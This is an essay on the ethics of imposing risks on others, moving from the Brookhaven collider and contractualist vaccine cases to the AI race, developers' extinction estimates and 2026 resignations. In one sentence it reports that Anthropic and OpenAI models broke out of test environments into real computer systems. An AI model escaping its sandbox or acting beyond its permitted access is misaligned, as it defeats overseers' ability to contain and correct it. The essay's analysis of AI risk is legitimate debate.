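Kent describes how two groups of physicists assessed whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would convert the whole Earth into an exotic form of matter. Both groups thought this extremely unlikely on theoretical grounds, and both used astronomical evidence, such as the survival of the Moon, to calculate upper limits on the risk. In its first draft, one group wrote that limits as high as about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". It removed such reassurances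 after Kent objected. The other group put its main limit at 2 in 100 million for a ten-year run, and wrote that the collider would be safe for 500 million years. If the true risk had been as high as that limit, the chance of destroying the Earth over 500 million years would have been about 63%.

These were upper limits, and the real risk may well have been zero. The physicists' own survival was at stake too, but they still called odds comfortable that they would never have accepted on a flight. They also had an interest in physics research going ahead, which is one reason Kent wants people with no stake in an experiment to help judge its safety.

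Dividing the risk equally may also have hidden its size. A risk of 2 in 100 million is about an American's annual risk of dying in a shark attack, which few people worry about. Multiplied by the 6 billion people then alive, it comes to 120 expected deaths. Kent doubts that anyone would have authorised a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. The head of a panel that defended the collider's safety called this multiplication "absurd". It is hard to see why, since although each person had good reason not to worry about their own small risk, the people running the collider were responsible for everyone's.

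People who face the same danger may still stand to gain very different amounts. If the stranger's machine works, he may earn $20 million, and each of his neighbours may get a free kettle. Some people, perhaps including him, would accept a one in ten chance of death for $20 million, but nobody would accept it for a kettle. By taking the risk himself, he shows that the gamble is worth it to him for $20 million, which is no evidence that it is worth it to his neighbours.

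He could try to make the bargain more even by sharing the profits, and his neighbours might then have some reason to agree, but the decision would still be theirs. The taxi driver in Häggström's example has to ask his passengers before he tries to jump the gap in the bridge, even though he would die with them if the car fell short.

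## When may someone impose a risk on people who did not choose it?

In 1981 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished two kinds of luck. *Option luck* is how a gamble turns out for someone who took it deliberately and could have declined it, such as a woman who makes money on shares. *Brute luck* is how a risk turns out for someone who did not gamble in that sense, such as a man whom a meteorite just misses. The distinction became the basis of luck egalitarianism, the view that people should live with the results of their own informed gambles, but that nobody should be worse off than others through bad brute luck.

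The same event can be option luck for one person and brute luck for another. If the stranger's machine explodes, he has lost a gamble he chose to take, but the ten people at supper did not choose the risk, just as they would not have chosen it if a meteorite had hit the house. A luck egalitarian can say that the stranger should compensate them, but that does not settle whether he may start the machine.

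### How people treat other people's luck

Two experiments tested whether people's sense of fairness follows Dworkin's distinction. In *Just Luck*, Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2010) recruited 119 students at a Norwegian business school and asked 78 of them to choose four times between a safe sum and a gamble with an even chance of 800 kroner or nothing. The safe sum was 400, 300, 200 or 25 kroner. All 78 gambled when it was 25, and only seven did when it was 400, the gamble's average payout.

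The researchers then paired students who had faced the same choice and pooled each pair's earnings. They told the students what both members of the pair had chosen and won, and asked them to divide the money. The other 41 students were spectators, who received a fixed fee and divided other students' pooled earnings.

When a lucky gambler was paired with an unlucky one, spectators split the money equally in more than 40% of cases. When a gambler was paired with someone who had taken the safe sum, they did so in only about 20%. From all the decisions, the researchers estimated that about 42% of the students thought people should keep whatever they ended up with, because everyone had had the same opportunities. About 29% wanted to equalise every difference. The other 29% would equalise between two gamblers but not between a gambler and someone who had taken the safe sum. The students who divided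 their own earnings kept far more for themselves, but the same mixture of views, combined with selfishness, could explain their choices.

The spectators gave unlucky gamblers a similar share of the money whether or not the gamble had been easy to avoid. The share was 34% when the safe sum had been 25 kroner, which left people with hardly any choice but to gamble, and 32% when it had been 200 or 300. These figures come from fewer than a hundred decisions, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

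*Are Individuals Luck Egalitarians?* (Tinghög, Andersson and Västfjäll, 2017) compares chosen with unchosen luck in an experiment with 126 students at Linköping University in Sweden. In the option luck sessions, each student chose between a safe 50 kronor and a coin toss for 150 or nothing. In the brute luck sessions, everybody's pay depended on the toss. Before the toss, the students said how they would divide an extra 100 kronor with an anonymous partner if the partner won, and if the partner lost. The researchers repeated the experiment with another 200 students, but this time the people dividing the money had no part in the toss.

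Across both experiments, students in the brute luck sessions gave losers an average of 42 kronor and winners 18, a gap of 24. Students in the option luck sessions gave losers 36 and winners 24, a gap of about 12. A difference this large between the two gaps would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. In the repeat experiment alone, the difference was smaller and could easily have been chance.

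People did not always reward caution, either. In the original experiment, students gave the least to partners who had taken the safe 50 kronor, even less than to winners who already had 150. Dividers who took no part in the toss gave cautious people more, but still less than they gave gamblers who lost.

Nobody in either experiment put another student in danger. The Norwegian students gambled with their own pay. In the Swedish brute luck sessions the experimenters did impose a gamble, but on volunteers who could win 150 kronor and could not lose anything they already had. The results show how people share money after a gamble, not whether they would let someone gamble with other people's safety. Money is also easy to share. The stranger could pay his neighbours something if his machine blinded them, but not if it killed them, and if a risk killed everybody, no one would be left to pay or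 receive compensation.

### A vaccine for a million children

Much of the recent debate about imposing risks takes place among contractualists, who follow T. M. Scanlon. According to Scanlon, an act is right if it can be justified to each person by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare the strongest objection any one person has to each option and choose the option where that objection is weakest. They do not add small objections together. In Scanlon's example, Jones is getting painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. A contractualist compares Jones's pain with the annoyance of a single viewer and frees him, even if millions are watching.

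A person's objection is harder to assess when it is uncertain whether she will be harmed. *Ex ante* contractualists look at each person's prospects beforehand and discount a possible harm by its improbability, so a one-in-a-thousand risk of death gives someone an objection a thousandth as strong as certain death would. *Ex post* contractualists look at how people will actually fare.

*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) clarifies the disagreement with a case in which a virus will kill a million children unless the authorities vaccinate them. The table lists the possibilities, including a later variation in which nobody knows who the victims will be.

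| | Children who die | Children with a paralysed leg | Each child's chance of dying, as far as anyone can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vaccine | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Paralysing vaccine | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Random vaccine | about 1,000 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Genetic vaccine, names known | 1,000 | 0 | 1 for the 1,000, 0 for the rest |
| Genetic vaccine, names unknown | 1,000 | 0 | 0.001 |

The random vaccine has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in each child. The genetic vaccine always fails in the 1,000 children who have a particular genetic trait and works in everyone else.

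Frick prefers the random vaccine to the paralysing one. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the argument by asking what we would do for one of the children, Ann, if we cared only about her. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10, a life with one paralysed leg 8 and an early death 0. The paralysing vaccine gives Ann 8 for certain, while the random one gives her 0.999 × 10, or 9.99, on average. We would choose the random vaccine for Ann, and the same calculation applies to every other child. Whatever happens, we can tell each child, or the parents of one who died, that we did what was best for that child on the evidence we had.

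An ex post contractualist replies that we know some children will die if we use the random vaccine, since the probability that it works for all million is less than 1 in 10^400. A child who dies loses a life worth 8 that the paralysing vaccine would have saved, while a child with a paralysed leg loses only 2. On this view, we should use the paralysing vaccine because its greatest individual loss is smaller.

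Rüger takes the ex post side but admits to finding the argument about Ann "very seductive". The argument is hard to fault, because a parent who insisted on the paralysing vaccine for everybody would be choosing something worse for their own child, given everything they knew.

The random vaccine is closer to the lifeboat than to the house, because every child dies without a vaccine and the random one cuts each child's chance of death from 1 to 0.001. The stranger's machine instead endangers people who were safe. On Rüger's scale, it lowers the expected value of their lives from 10 to 9 unless it also benefits them. If success raised the value of their lives to *b*, they would break even when 0.9*b* = 10, which means their lives would have to become about 11% better. A kettle would not improve their lives that much, but some people believe advanced AI could, by greatly lengthening them.

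Even a large benefit would not justify the risk the stranger imposes, because the argument for the random vaccine requires it to be better for every child than every alternative. The stranger has safer alternatives that might give his neighbours the same benefit. Similarly, if a perfect vaccine were a week away and the virus a month away, nobody could defend the random vaccine by saying that it is better than a paralysed leg.

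### Victims already marked out by their genes

If the doctors know which 1,000 children the genetic vaccine will fail, Frick rejects it in favour of the paralysing vaccine, because those children face certain death and nobody can tell them that the policy was in their interest. But if nobody knows who they are, and finding out would be too expensive or take too long, then each child again has one chance in a thousand of dying, as far as anyone can tell. In that case, Frick thinks the genetic vaccine is as justifiable as the random one.

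Spiekermann, who calls his own version of the case "Someone is Doomed", disagrees. If victims of a random process survive to ask for a reason, we can truthfully tell them that the process could easily have gone the other way. We can't say that to children whose genes determined that they would be victims, because a child with different genes would have been somebody else.

In reply, Frick imagines that you have a ticket for a draw that a truly random device will decide, and someone offers to swap it for a scratch card with the same odds plus a little cash. Frick thinks you would be foolish to refuse, even though the card is already a winner or a loser. He also does not think it is worse to suffer a harm that was settled in advance than one that was still open. Spiekermann answers that the buyer of a losing scratch card could easily have picked another, whereas the doomed children had no winning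 card available to them.

Both have a point, but about different times. Parents choosing in advance have no reason to prefer the random vaccine, since their child's prospects are the same. Spiekermann has found an explanation that we can give afterwards to victims of the random vaccine but not to victims of the genetic one, though it seems a small consolation. If the random vaccine killed 1,100 children and the genetic one 1,000, few people would accept a hundred more deaths so that the survivors of a bad outcome could hear a better explanation.

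Rüger criticises Frick from the opposite direction, arguing that names make no difference. Suppose doctors have tested all the children and found 1,000 for whom the vaccine won't work, but a computer failure has destroyed the names. A second genetic vaccine will fail a different 1,000, whose names are also unknown. The doctors pick one vaccine at random and then recover the names. Rüger thinks they should not switch to the other vaccine, because that would merely favour one set of children over another. But if the names don't matter at that point, it is odd that they should determine whether the vaccine was permissible in the first place.

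In another of Rüger's cases, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them strong and one weak. He will kill all 26 unless you tell him to shoot either at the weak box, which will kill the person inside, or at the 25 strong ones, where flying glass will disfigure but not kill the people inside. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should save her life. Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and that disfigurement reduces a life's value from 10 to 9.5. For each hostage, shooting at the strong boxes has an expected value of 9.52, and shooting at the weak box 9.62. The ex ante view therefore implies that you should let the person in the weak box die.

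Rüger cannot see why covering the boxes should make such a difference. The result also depends on the number of hostages: with 20 instead of 26, the figures would favour saving the person in the weak box, although nobody's possible injury would have changed. Defenders of Frick's view can accept all this, because every hostage who cared only about surviving in good health would ask for the same thing. But they would then be agreeing to sacrifice a life to spare other people lesser injuries, which contractualists wanted to avoid when they refused to add up the football fans' annoyance.

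Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, proposes a position in between. If it is already settled that an action will kill a particular person, that person has a full objection, even if nobody knows who it is. Before acting, a leader could apologize to "the person with this genetic trait" and would be addressing a real individual. If the victim depends on a random process that hasn't happened yet, there is no particular person to address, and each person's objection is only as strong as their risk. On this view the random vaccine is permissible, and the genetic one is not, whether or not anyone knows who would die.

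Steuwer supports this with the example of a doctor who must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients with different diseases. The doctor doesn't know which patient has which disease, so their prospects seem the same to her. But she knows that whatever she does will help one at the other's expense, so their interests still conflict.

This is a good argument when only the victims' identity is unknown. It helps less with the stranger, who doesn't know whether there will be any victims. If the casting is cracked, the ten people next door are as doomed as the children with the trait, and if it is sound, they are safe. He can't apologize to the victims of a crack that may not exist, so he has to act on an estimate of the risk, as the physicists did before the Trinity test and AI developers do now.

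Frick would tell each child that the vaccine was likely to help, "given justifiable limits on the resources" for finding out more. Only someone who has already made a reasonable effort to find out more can use this defence. A stranger who could find the crack in an afternoon can't defend himself by citing the one-in-ten odds.

### How much do the numbers matter?

Ex ante contractualists can make a risk look trivial by spreading it over enough people. The philosopher Michael Otsuka devised a series of cases to test this in *Risking life and limb* (2015). As Steuwer retells them, a comet carrying a deadly pathogen is heading for the American Midwest, and the government has two ways to save millions of lives. It can release a hazard over Florida that will cause a man called Bob Johnson to lose a leg. Or it can release dust over California that will kill exactly one of 40 million people, who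 has an unknown genetic weakness.

Each Californian has a one in 40 million chance of dying, which is comparable to everyday risks such as crossing a road. If that risk gives each of them only a trivial objection, Bob's objection to losing his leg is stronger, and the government should release the dust. Most people would think that wrong, since somebody will die to save Bob's leg. Otsuka points out that the small risks add up to the death of a real person, whereas no one person suffers the combined annoyance of football fans.

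In the next case, the dust is replaced by a giant roulette wheel in the sky that spins at random and drops a ball that will kill one Californian. Nobody is doomed in advance any more, but Otsuka still thinks the government should take Bob's leg. Steuwer would forbid the dust but allow the wheel. Spiekermann discusses a comparison in which the alternative to the wheel is to make one Californian quadriplegic, and that person's genes already determine that he will be the victim. Otsuka thinks the wheel is harder to justify, because death is worse than paralysis and the wheel's equal chances count for little. Spiekermann replies that the person the ball kills could easily have escaped, which is at least a reason in favour of the wheel, though he doesn't insist that it is decisive.

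The wheel gives all 40 million Californians equal odds of being the one killed, yet anyone who shares Otsuka's judgment would rather take one man's leg. Equal odds don't make it right to kill someone when a much smaller harm would do.

Steuwer then changes how the risk is spread while keeping the average number of deaths at one. In one case, a separate gun points at each Californian and has a one in 40 million chance of firing. The chance that at least one person will die is 63%, that at least two will die is 26%, and that at least three will die is 8%. Some ex post contractualists would count a victim's full objection only if it is certain that someone will die. Steuwer objects that this gives certainty too much weight. When a coin toss decides whether A or B is harmed, there is a tiny chance that the coin lands on its edge and neither is harmed, but that can hardly make a large moral difference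 to tossing it.

In the last case the government releases a gas that will probably do nothing but has a one in 40 million chance of killing every Californian. This is a common-fate risk, like the stranger's machine. Ex post contractualists can no longer point to somebody who is likely to die, because even the worst-off Californian has only a one in 40 million chance of dying. They could condemn the gas by adding up 40 million small objections, but they refused to do that for the viewers of the match. Steuwer concludes that they should permit the gas, although they forbid the wheel, which kills the same number of people on average.

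That is a serious weakness in contractualism as a guide to catastrophes. The odds in the gas case are close to the limit that physicists put on the danger from the Brookhaven collider. Kent objected to the collider by counting expected deaths, and contractualists who refuse to add up objections have no obvious way to agree with him. But this weakness does not help justify imposing a large risk. Each of the ten people at supper has a strong objection to a one in ten chance of death, even without counting the objections of the others.

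Frick describes a trapped miner, Jones, whom rescuers can save only by spending money that would otherwise make the mine safer for 100 others, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. The safety work would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue Jones because nobody else has as strong an objection. If the work would instead protect 1,000 miners and save 20 lives on average, Frick grants that this reasoning "goes too far" and that concern for the total loss of life should at some point prevail.

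Rüger calls this repair ad hoc. If ex ante contractualists may appeal to the total loss when their theory gives a bad answer, so may their opponents, who could then accept the random vaccine because a million paralysed legs would be too great a loss. Both sides seem to need the repair. For risks that might kill everybody, the verdict would depend more on the total loss than on contractualism.

### Exchanging risks

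Another way to justify a risk is to show that the person exposed to it imposes similar risks on others. The legal scholar George Fletcher proposed this in 1972 as a way to understand accident law. Two drivers on the same road endanger each other in roughly the same way, and so do two pilots in the same airspace. Fletcher thought that if they have an accident despite taking normal care, whoever suffers the loss should bear it. But if a plane crashes into a house, the plane's owner should pay, because people at home don't impose a comparable risk on the people flying over them.

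Fletcher was writing about who should pay for an accident, which is a different question from who may take a risk. A pilot, for example, may fly over houses provided the airline pays for any damage. Reciprocal risks can also be very dangerous. If ten neighbours each started a machine with an independent one in ten chance of destroying the whole street, the risks would be reciprocal, but the street would have about a 35% chance of surviving.

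The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the idea of exchange to decide which risks are permissible. He starts from a presumption that everyone has a right not to face risks that other people create, but he allows an exception if the risk is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, people who never drive still depend on ambulances and deliveries, so a fair system of traffic can justify the small danger that drivers impose on them, even if they endanger no one in return.

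Hansson's condition would rule out the street of exploding machines, because that system makes everybody worse off. It also requires the person who creates the risk to justify it to the person exposed. Deciding what belongs to the system is difficult. The stranger might say that his neighbours benefit every day from inventions that were once dangerous, and that his machine is just the next one. If that were enough, the general benefit of technology would excuse any device, however dangerous. The neighbours can reasonably ask him to show that they would lose something if the system excluded machines like his. They can have electric light, for example, without allowing a one in ten chance of death.

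Companies that build dangerous AI systems expose one another to similar risks, as pilots sharing airspace do. Most people build no such systems, so they are more like the people in the houses below, who bear the risk without imposing a similar one in return.

### Asking people first

The simplest justification for exposing someone to a risk is that she agreed to it. Häggström's taxi driver can stop if one of his passengers refuses. Doctors also ask patients for informed consent, and a patient who refuses an operation bears most of the consequences herself.

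Hansson argues that this model doesn't transfer to decisions that affect many people at once. A bridge, a power station or a new railway puts thousands of people at some risk, and if each had a veto, one refusal would stop it. Even if each of 10,000 residents were 99.9% likely to say yes, and they decided independently, the chance that all of them would agree is about 1 in 22,000. Refusing to build can also harm people. Those who would die on the old road without the bridge could veto the decision not to build it, and then neither option would be allowed.

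Contractualists face the same trouble. *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (Fried 2015) examines the principles they offer as alternatives to adding up harms and benefits. Fried argues that many of these principles still add them up under another name, and that the rest work only in unusual cases and "would rule out all action" if applied to ordinary risky activities. Spiekermann likewise argues that people may not reject a policy merely because they turned out to lose from it, since allowing this would keep society in its present state.

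These arguments show that a risk can be permissible without everyone's agreement, but not that agreement is unimportant or that someone who could ask for it needn't. The stranger, for example, could ask the ten neighbours. A veto over large risks would also block far less than a veto over every risk. If a community let any resident block a project with more than a one in a million annual chance of killing her, it could still build most of its bridges.

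Communities usually get round this problem by voting or electing a council, which lets a majority accept a risk on behalf of people who would refuse it. This is easier to defend when the danger is small, the majority shares it, and there will be another chance to reconsider. If the risk is that everyone dies, the majority shares it, but nobody could reconsider afterwards. Hansson's problem is a good reason not to demand that AI developers get consent from all eight billion people, but it doesn't explain why no legislature has voted on the risk.

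### Conditions for a created risk

Together, these views would permit a risk much smaller and more useful than the stranger's. Suppose he wants to install a boiler to heat every house in the street, where the cold kills somebody most winters. The boiler has a one in ten million chance of exploding each year.

Frick could allow it if every household had better prospects with the boiler than with any other available option, including a safer model, a site further away or a month's delay for testing. An ex post contractualist could allow it too, since a very improbable death gives a weaker objection than the deaths from cold. Hansson would want the street to share the benefits and dangers fairly, so the house next to the boiler might get free heating. If the residents decided as a community, they would need to know the odds and be able to refuse, at least by a vote. The stranger would also have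 to inspect the castings, since he can't treat as chance what he could easily find out.

People can disagree about which of these conditions are essential. A risk might meet one condition and fail another. For example, a sensible flood defence might go ahead against the wishes of a few residents. Taking a one in ten chance of killing ten people who were safe, without asking them and for a product they may not want, meets none of the conditions.

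None of these conditions relies on the equal-claims argument for drawing lots. The boiler could be permissible even though the family next door faces a greater risk than anyone else in the street, and the machine is still impermissible even though all ten neighbours face the same risk.

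## Does competition between AI developers make the risk unavoidable?

The stranger has another defence if a rival with a workshop on the other side of the house is about to start the same kind of machine. The ten people at supper will then be in danger even if the stranger leaves his own machine off, so he can deny that he is putting safe people at risk. AI developers make a similar argument for building systems that they believe could kill everyone.

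### What insiders said in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Coxon wrote that both companies were racing towards "self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many who sound measured in the press admit in private that they are afraid.

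He thought many people at OpenAI carried on because they had not taken in how much was at stake. In his view, people at Anthropic had taken it in, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first.

Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of over 10% within a decade in a reply backing Coxon. Axios quotes him as adding that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and the fear of "less responsible" competitors.

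Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists other estimates. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters that leave most people alive. People at AI labs may use "10%" as shorthand for great uncertainty.

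Critics suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. That doesn't explain Coxon's warning well, since he was leaving and accused both companies by name. Whatever the true odds are, the warnings show what some developers believe. Unlike the ferry captain who miscounted his passengers, a company whose senior staff talk of a one in ten chance cannot plead an honest mistake.

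Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked a much larger group, 272 experts, to estimate a broader set of dangers in late 2025, and published the results in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Its definition of a catastrophe covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to things like democracy and privacy.

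If companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, five stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. The researchers did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe was, and adding the percentages would not give that figure because the dangers overlap. The figures also don't directly support Hubinger's estimate, because a $100 billion loss counts as a catastrophe here and is far from extinction. Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier tournament whose forecasters put the chance that AI wipes out humanity this century at roughly 3%.

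One of the 24 risks was that competition would lead companies or states to release unsafe systems. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing changed and 7% with pragmatic precautions, so they evidently thought such precautions could remove more than half of the danger. But the researchers described the precautions in a single sentence, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

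### The case for joining the race

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the most detailed version of the developers' argument. It starts from the claim that AI improves predictably as developers use more computing power, and that this will probably continue. It says the company might prefer a transition lasting centuries but has to prepare for the outcomes it expects.

They also argued that safety researchers need the most advanced models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety techniques work only on large models. If such models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody has to produce convincing evidence of it, and a laboratory that stayed far behind could not do that.

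In a later passage, quoted by the commenter kouteiheika on Hacker News, Anthropic calls this strategy "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is "coming regardless", the company thinks it better to have safety-focused developers at the front than to leave the field to others. Amodei expects others to go on, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) quotes him as calling the transition "both turbulent and inevitable". He gives a reason in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), where he says that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, and that so much money makes it very hard for civilisation to impose any restraint.

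The argument from competition is a serious one. Suppose a careless firm is certain to build a system with a 12% chance of killing everyone, and a careful firm could reduce the chance to 10% by joining in, because the careless firm would copy its safety methods. A rule that kept the careful firm out would make everybody less safe. The careful firm would be like the camper in Robinson's example. Once the forest is on fire, everyone should want the camper to burn the farmer's field.

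But the careful firm also has to be sure that it won't make the careless one hurry. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that competitive races could lead companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy systems, with catastrophic results, and promised to make "every effort" not to speed up dangerous technology. It also described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and said that in that case "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". It said it would act as though this scenario might be true until it had enough evidence against it.

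That promise is hard to reconcile with training ever stronger models while the head of alignment research says there is no plan for the strongest. The company could reply that it can take a scenario seriously without assuming it is true, and that it is still collecting evidence. But according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), Anthropic has also removed a pledge to halt development if it failed to control its models' risks.

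Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because new technologies develop where there is money to be made and regulation changes where that is. He is right that governments can change what companies find profitable, but a single company can't do that by deciding to stop. Whether the risk is avoidable therefore depends on whether the choice belongs to governments or to a single company.

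### Two firms and ten percentage points

In an example with invented numbers, two firms, A and B, can each build a very powerful system. If only one builds, it can take its time, but there is still an 8% chance that everyone dies. If both build, they hurry, and the chance is 10%.

| Who builds | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|
| Both firms | 10% |
| Only one firm | 8% |
| Neither firm | 0 |

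If B will build whatever happens, A can reduce the risk by only 2 percentage points by staying out, and the same is true for B if A will build. But if both stay out, the risk falls by all 10 points. If each firm accepts responsibility for only 2 points, neither accepts responsibility for the other 6.

The 6 points disappear because each firm assumes in its baseline that the other will build. If A assumed instead that B would stay out, A would find that its own decision to build added 8 points. Both calculations are correct, but each gives only the effect of one firm's choice under one assumption about the other, not what the two could do together.

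Even 2 percentage points of risk amount to 160 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive, by the method Adrian Kent applied to the particle collider. A firm that can prove its rival will go ahead anyway has therefore shown only that most of the risk is beyond its control, and it still has to justify the 2 points it adds.

Firms can also influence one another. Let *r* be the chance that B stops if A stops. If A stops, the remaining risk is 8(1 − *r*) per cent. A might instead keep building and use its position to argue for a joint halt. If *s* is the chance that this leads both firms to stop before anything goes wrong, the risk is 10(1 − *s*) per cent. Staying in the race is safer only when *s* is greater than 0.2 + 0.8*r*. If B would never follow A's example, A needs more than a 20 per cent chance of bringing about a joint halt. If there is a one in four chance that B would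 follow, A needs more than 40 per cent.

A company like Anthropic would say that these numbers are too pessimistic about it, because in them A's presence always makes the world more dangerous. In the previous example, a careful firm cuts the risk from 12% to 10%, so A should join if B would keep building whatever A did. But if there is a one in four chance that B would stop when A does, A's withdrawal leaves a risk of 9%. Building is then safer only if it gives A more than a 10% chance of getting both firms to stop. A firm can therefore make the systems around it safer and still be wrong to build, if its refusal would be likely enough to make the others stop.

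Nobody knows the real values of *r* and *s*, and people who work for a company have motives to be optimistic about their influence inside the race. Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, sides with campaigners who want companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness (SURA). He thinks it obvious that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever others do. This is right for a firm whose withdrawal would reduce the danger, but it assumes without argument that someone who sincerely believes withdrawal would increase the danger is wrong. Thoughtful people can disagree about what stopping would achieve, and the essayist Scott Alexander, for example, opposes SURA.

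### A small risk, taken many times

A developer could also argue that the risk from any one model is small enough to accept. Häggström's 2025 paper, which opens with the taxi driver at the bridge, is partly about this argument. Although an AI company offers the public far more than the five minutes the driver would save, Häggström thinks it has less licence to take risks than the driver, because far more people are in danger, at odds that nobody knows.

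Häggström would accept a 10<sup>−30</sup> chance that a new model ends civilisation, because crossing a street may be more likely to end it. If the chance were one in a million, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He doesn't treat that calculation as decisive, because theorists disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms. But he thinks the current risk is in double-digit percentages, far above any limit he would accept, and that developers should have to show that a model's risk is small before they release it.

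In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term *Faust parameter* for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development, and gave his own as 2%. He reasoned that humanity also faces other dangers and that AI might save us from them. Nick Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with surgery follows similar reasoning.

Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If 2% is acceptable for one company's next release, it is presumably acceptable for its later releases and its competitors' releases too. The chance of surviving 35 independent risks of 2% is 0.98<sup>35</sup>, or about 49%, so humanity would be more likely than not to die out even if every company stayed within the limit each time. Aaronson's limit was for AI development as a whole, so the warning applies to anyone who applies it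 to each product.

The risks may not be independent, though. If models are dangerous only when they all share some flaw, 35 releases together may be hardly riskier than one, because without that flaw all 35 are safe. But this is less reassuring when the models differ. Each generation can do things the last couldn't, so surviving a weaker model is little evidence that a stronger one is safe.

Another reply comes from a commenter on the LessWrong forum essay *On extinction risk over time and AI*, whose argument resembles Häggström's. The commenter says success might end the series of risks, because a safe superintelligence could protect people from later dangers. That could justify a single careful attempt, but it is a poor defence of a race in which several companies release one model after another, each taking a new risk before anyone has succeeded.

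### Who can stop what

Whether the risk is avoidable depends on who is acting, just as a doctor with one ventilator can't prevent a shortage that the state could have prevented. A single firm controls its own models and has some influence over its rivals. All the existing firms together could remove the danger they create, at least until someone founds a new firm. Governments can bind new firms and firms that refuse to join an agreement, but only within their own territory. If the governments of the few countries that are home to the leading developers agreed, they could prevent most of the risk.

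An executive who calls advanced AI inevitable may be right that his own firm can't prevent it, but it doesn't follow that the firms as a group, or governments, are equally powerless. The experts Saeri and colleagues questioned gave developers and governments the greatest responsibility for dealing with AI's risks, and rated users and the general public as the most vulnerable. The researchers describe a collective-action problem, in which a company that slows down bears the loss itself while everyone shares the benefit.

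Häggström compares the companies' conduct to always cheating in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Such players need a law or a penalty to stop them. But if the heads of the companies are afraid of dying, each may prefer to stop as long as the others do too. They would then need only a reliable way to check on one another. A firm that hasn't offered to stop on that condition can hardly say that its rivals make stopping impossible.

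Häggström is less sure what would count as the public's permission. He accepts that giving everyone a veto would stop most large projects, and asks instead for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. Such elections would give a government the authority, which no company has, to accept or refuse the risk.

### Citing a race that one helps to run

Under New York's rule on necessity, a person who is at fault for an emergency can't use it as an excuse, and AI companies did much to create the competition they face. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar aim but didn't trust DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later didn't trust OpenAI. Their suspicions may all have been justified, but each new company gave the others one more competitor to worry about.

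A company that joined the race late can truthfully say that it was already under way, but this excuse is weaker once the company is in front. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei warns about, and its rivals have to measure themselves against it. OpenAI also contributes to the race. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke out of their test environments and into real computer systems over the summer of 2026. Both companies paused some of their evaluations to add safeguards, but Nolan reports that OpenAI still began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

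By the time the ferry captain cut the straws, he had already sold the tickets and could do nothing to make the boat large enough. An AI company in a race is still adding to the risk. Each new model it releases gives its competitors a reason to hurry, so it can't treat the race as something outside its control, as the captain could treat the waves.

It might still be right to build today. As with the captain, we can approve of someone's choice as the best one left and still blame them for having so few. If every alternative is worse, a firm should build as carefully as it can and answer for whatever it did to bring the situation about. Coxon thinks that a company would need "extraordinary confidence" that no better course exists before taking this step, and that the decision isn't one for a private company to make. Häggström makes the general point that explaining a behaviour doesn't automatically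 excuse it.

### Could they stop together?

By late 2026, support for slowing down was greater than one would expect from the developers' argument. In July, more than 1,300 employees of the leading companies signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, endorsed voluntary steps and binding rules. Coxon was hopeful because he thought the summer's break-ins had made it easier for American companies to reach an agreement.

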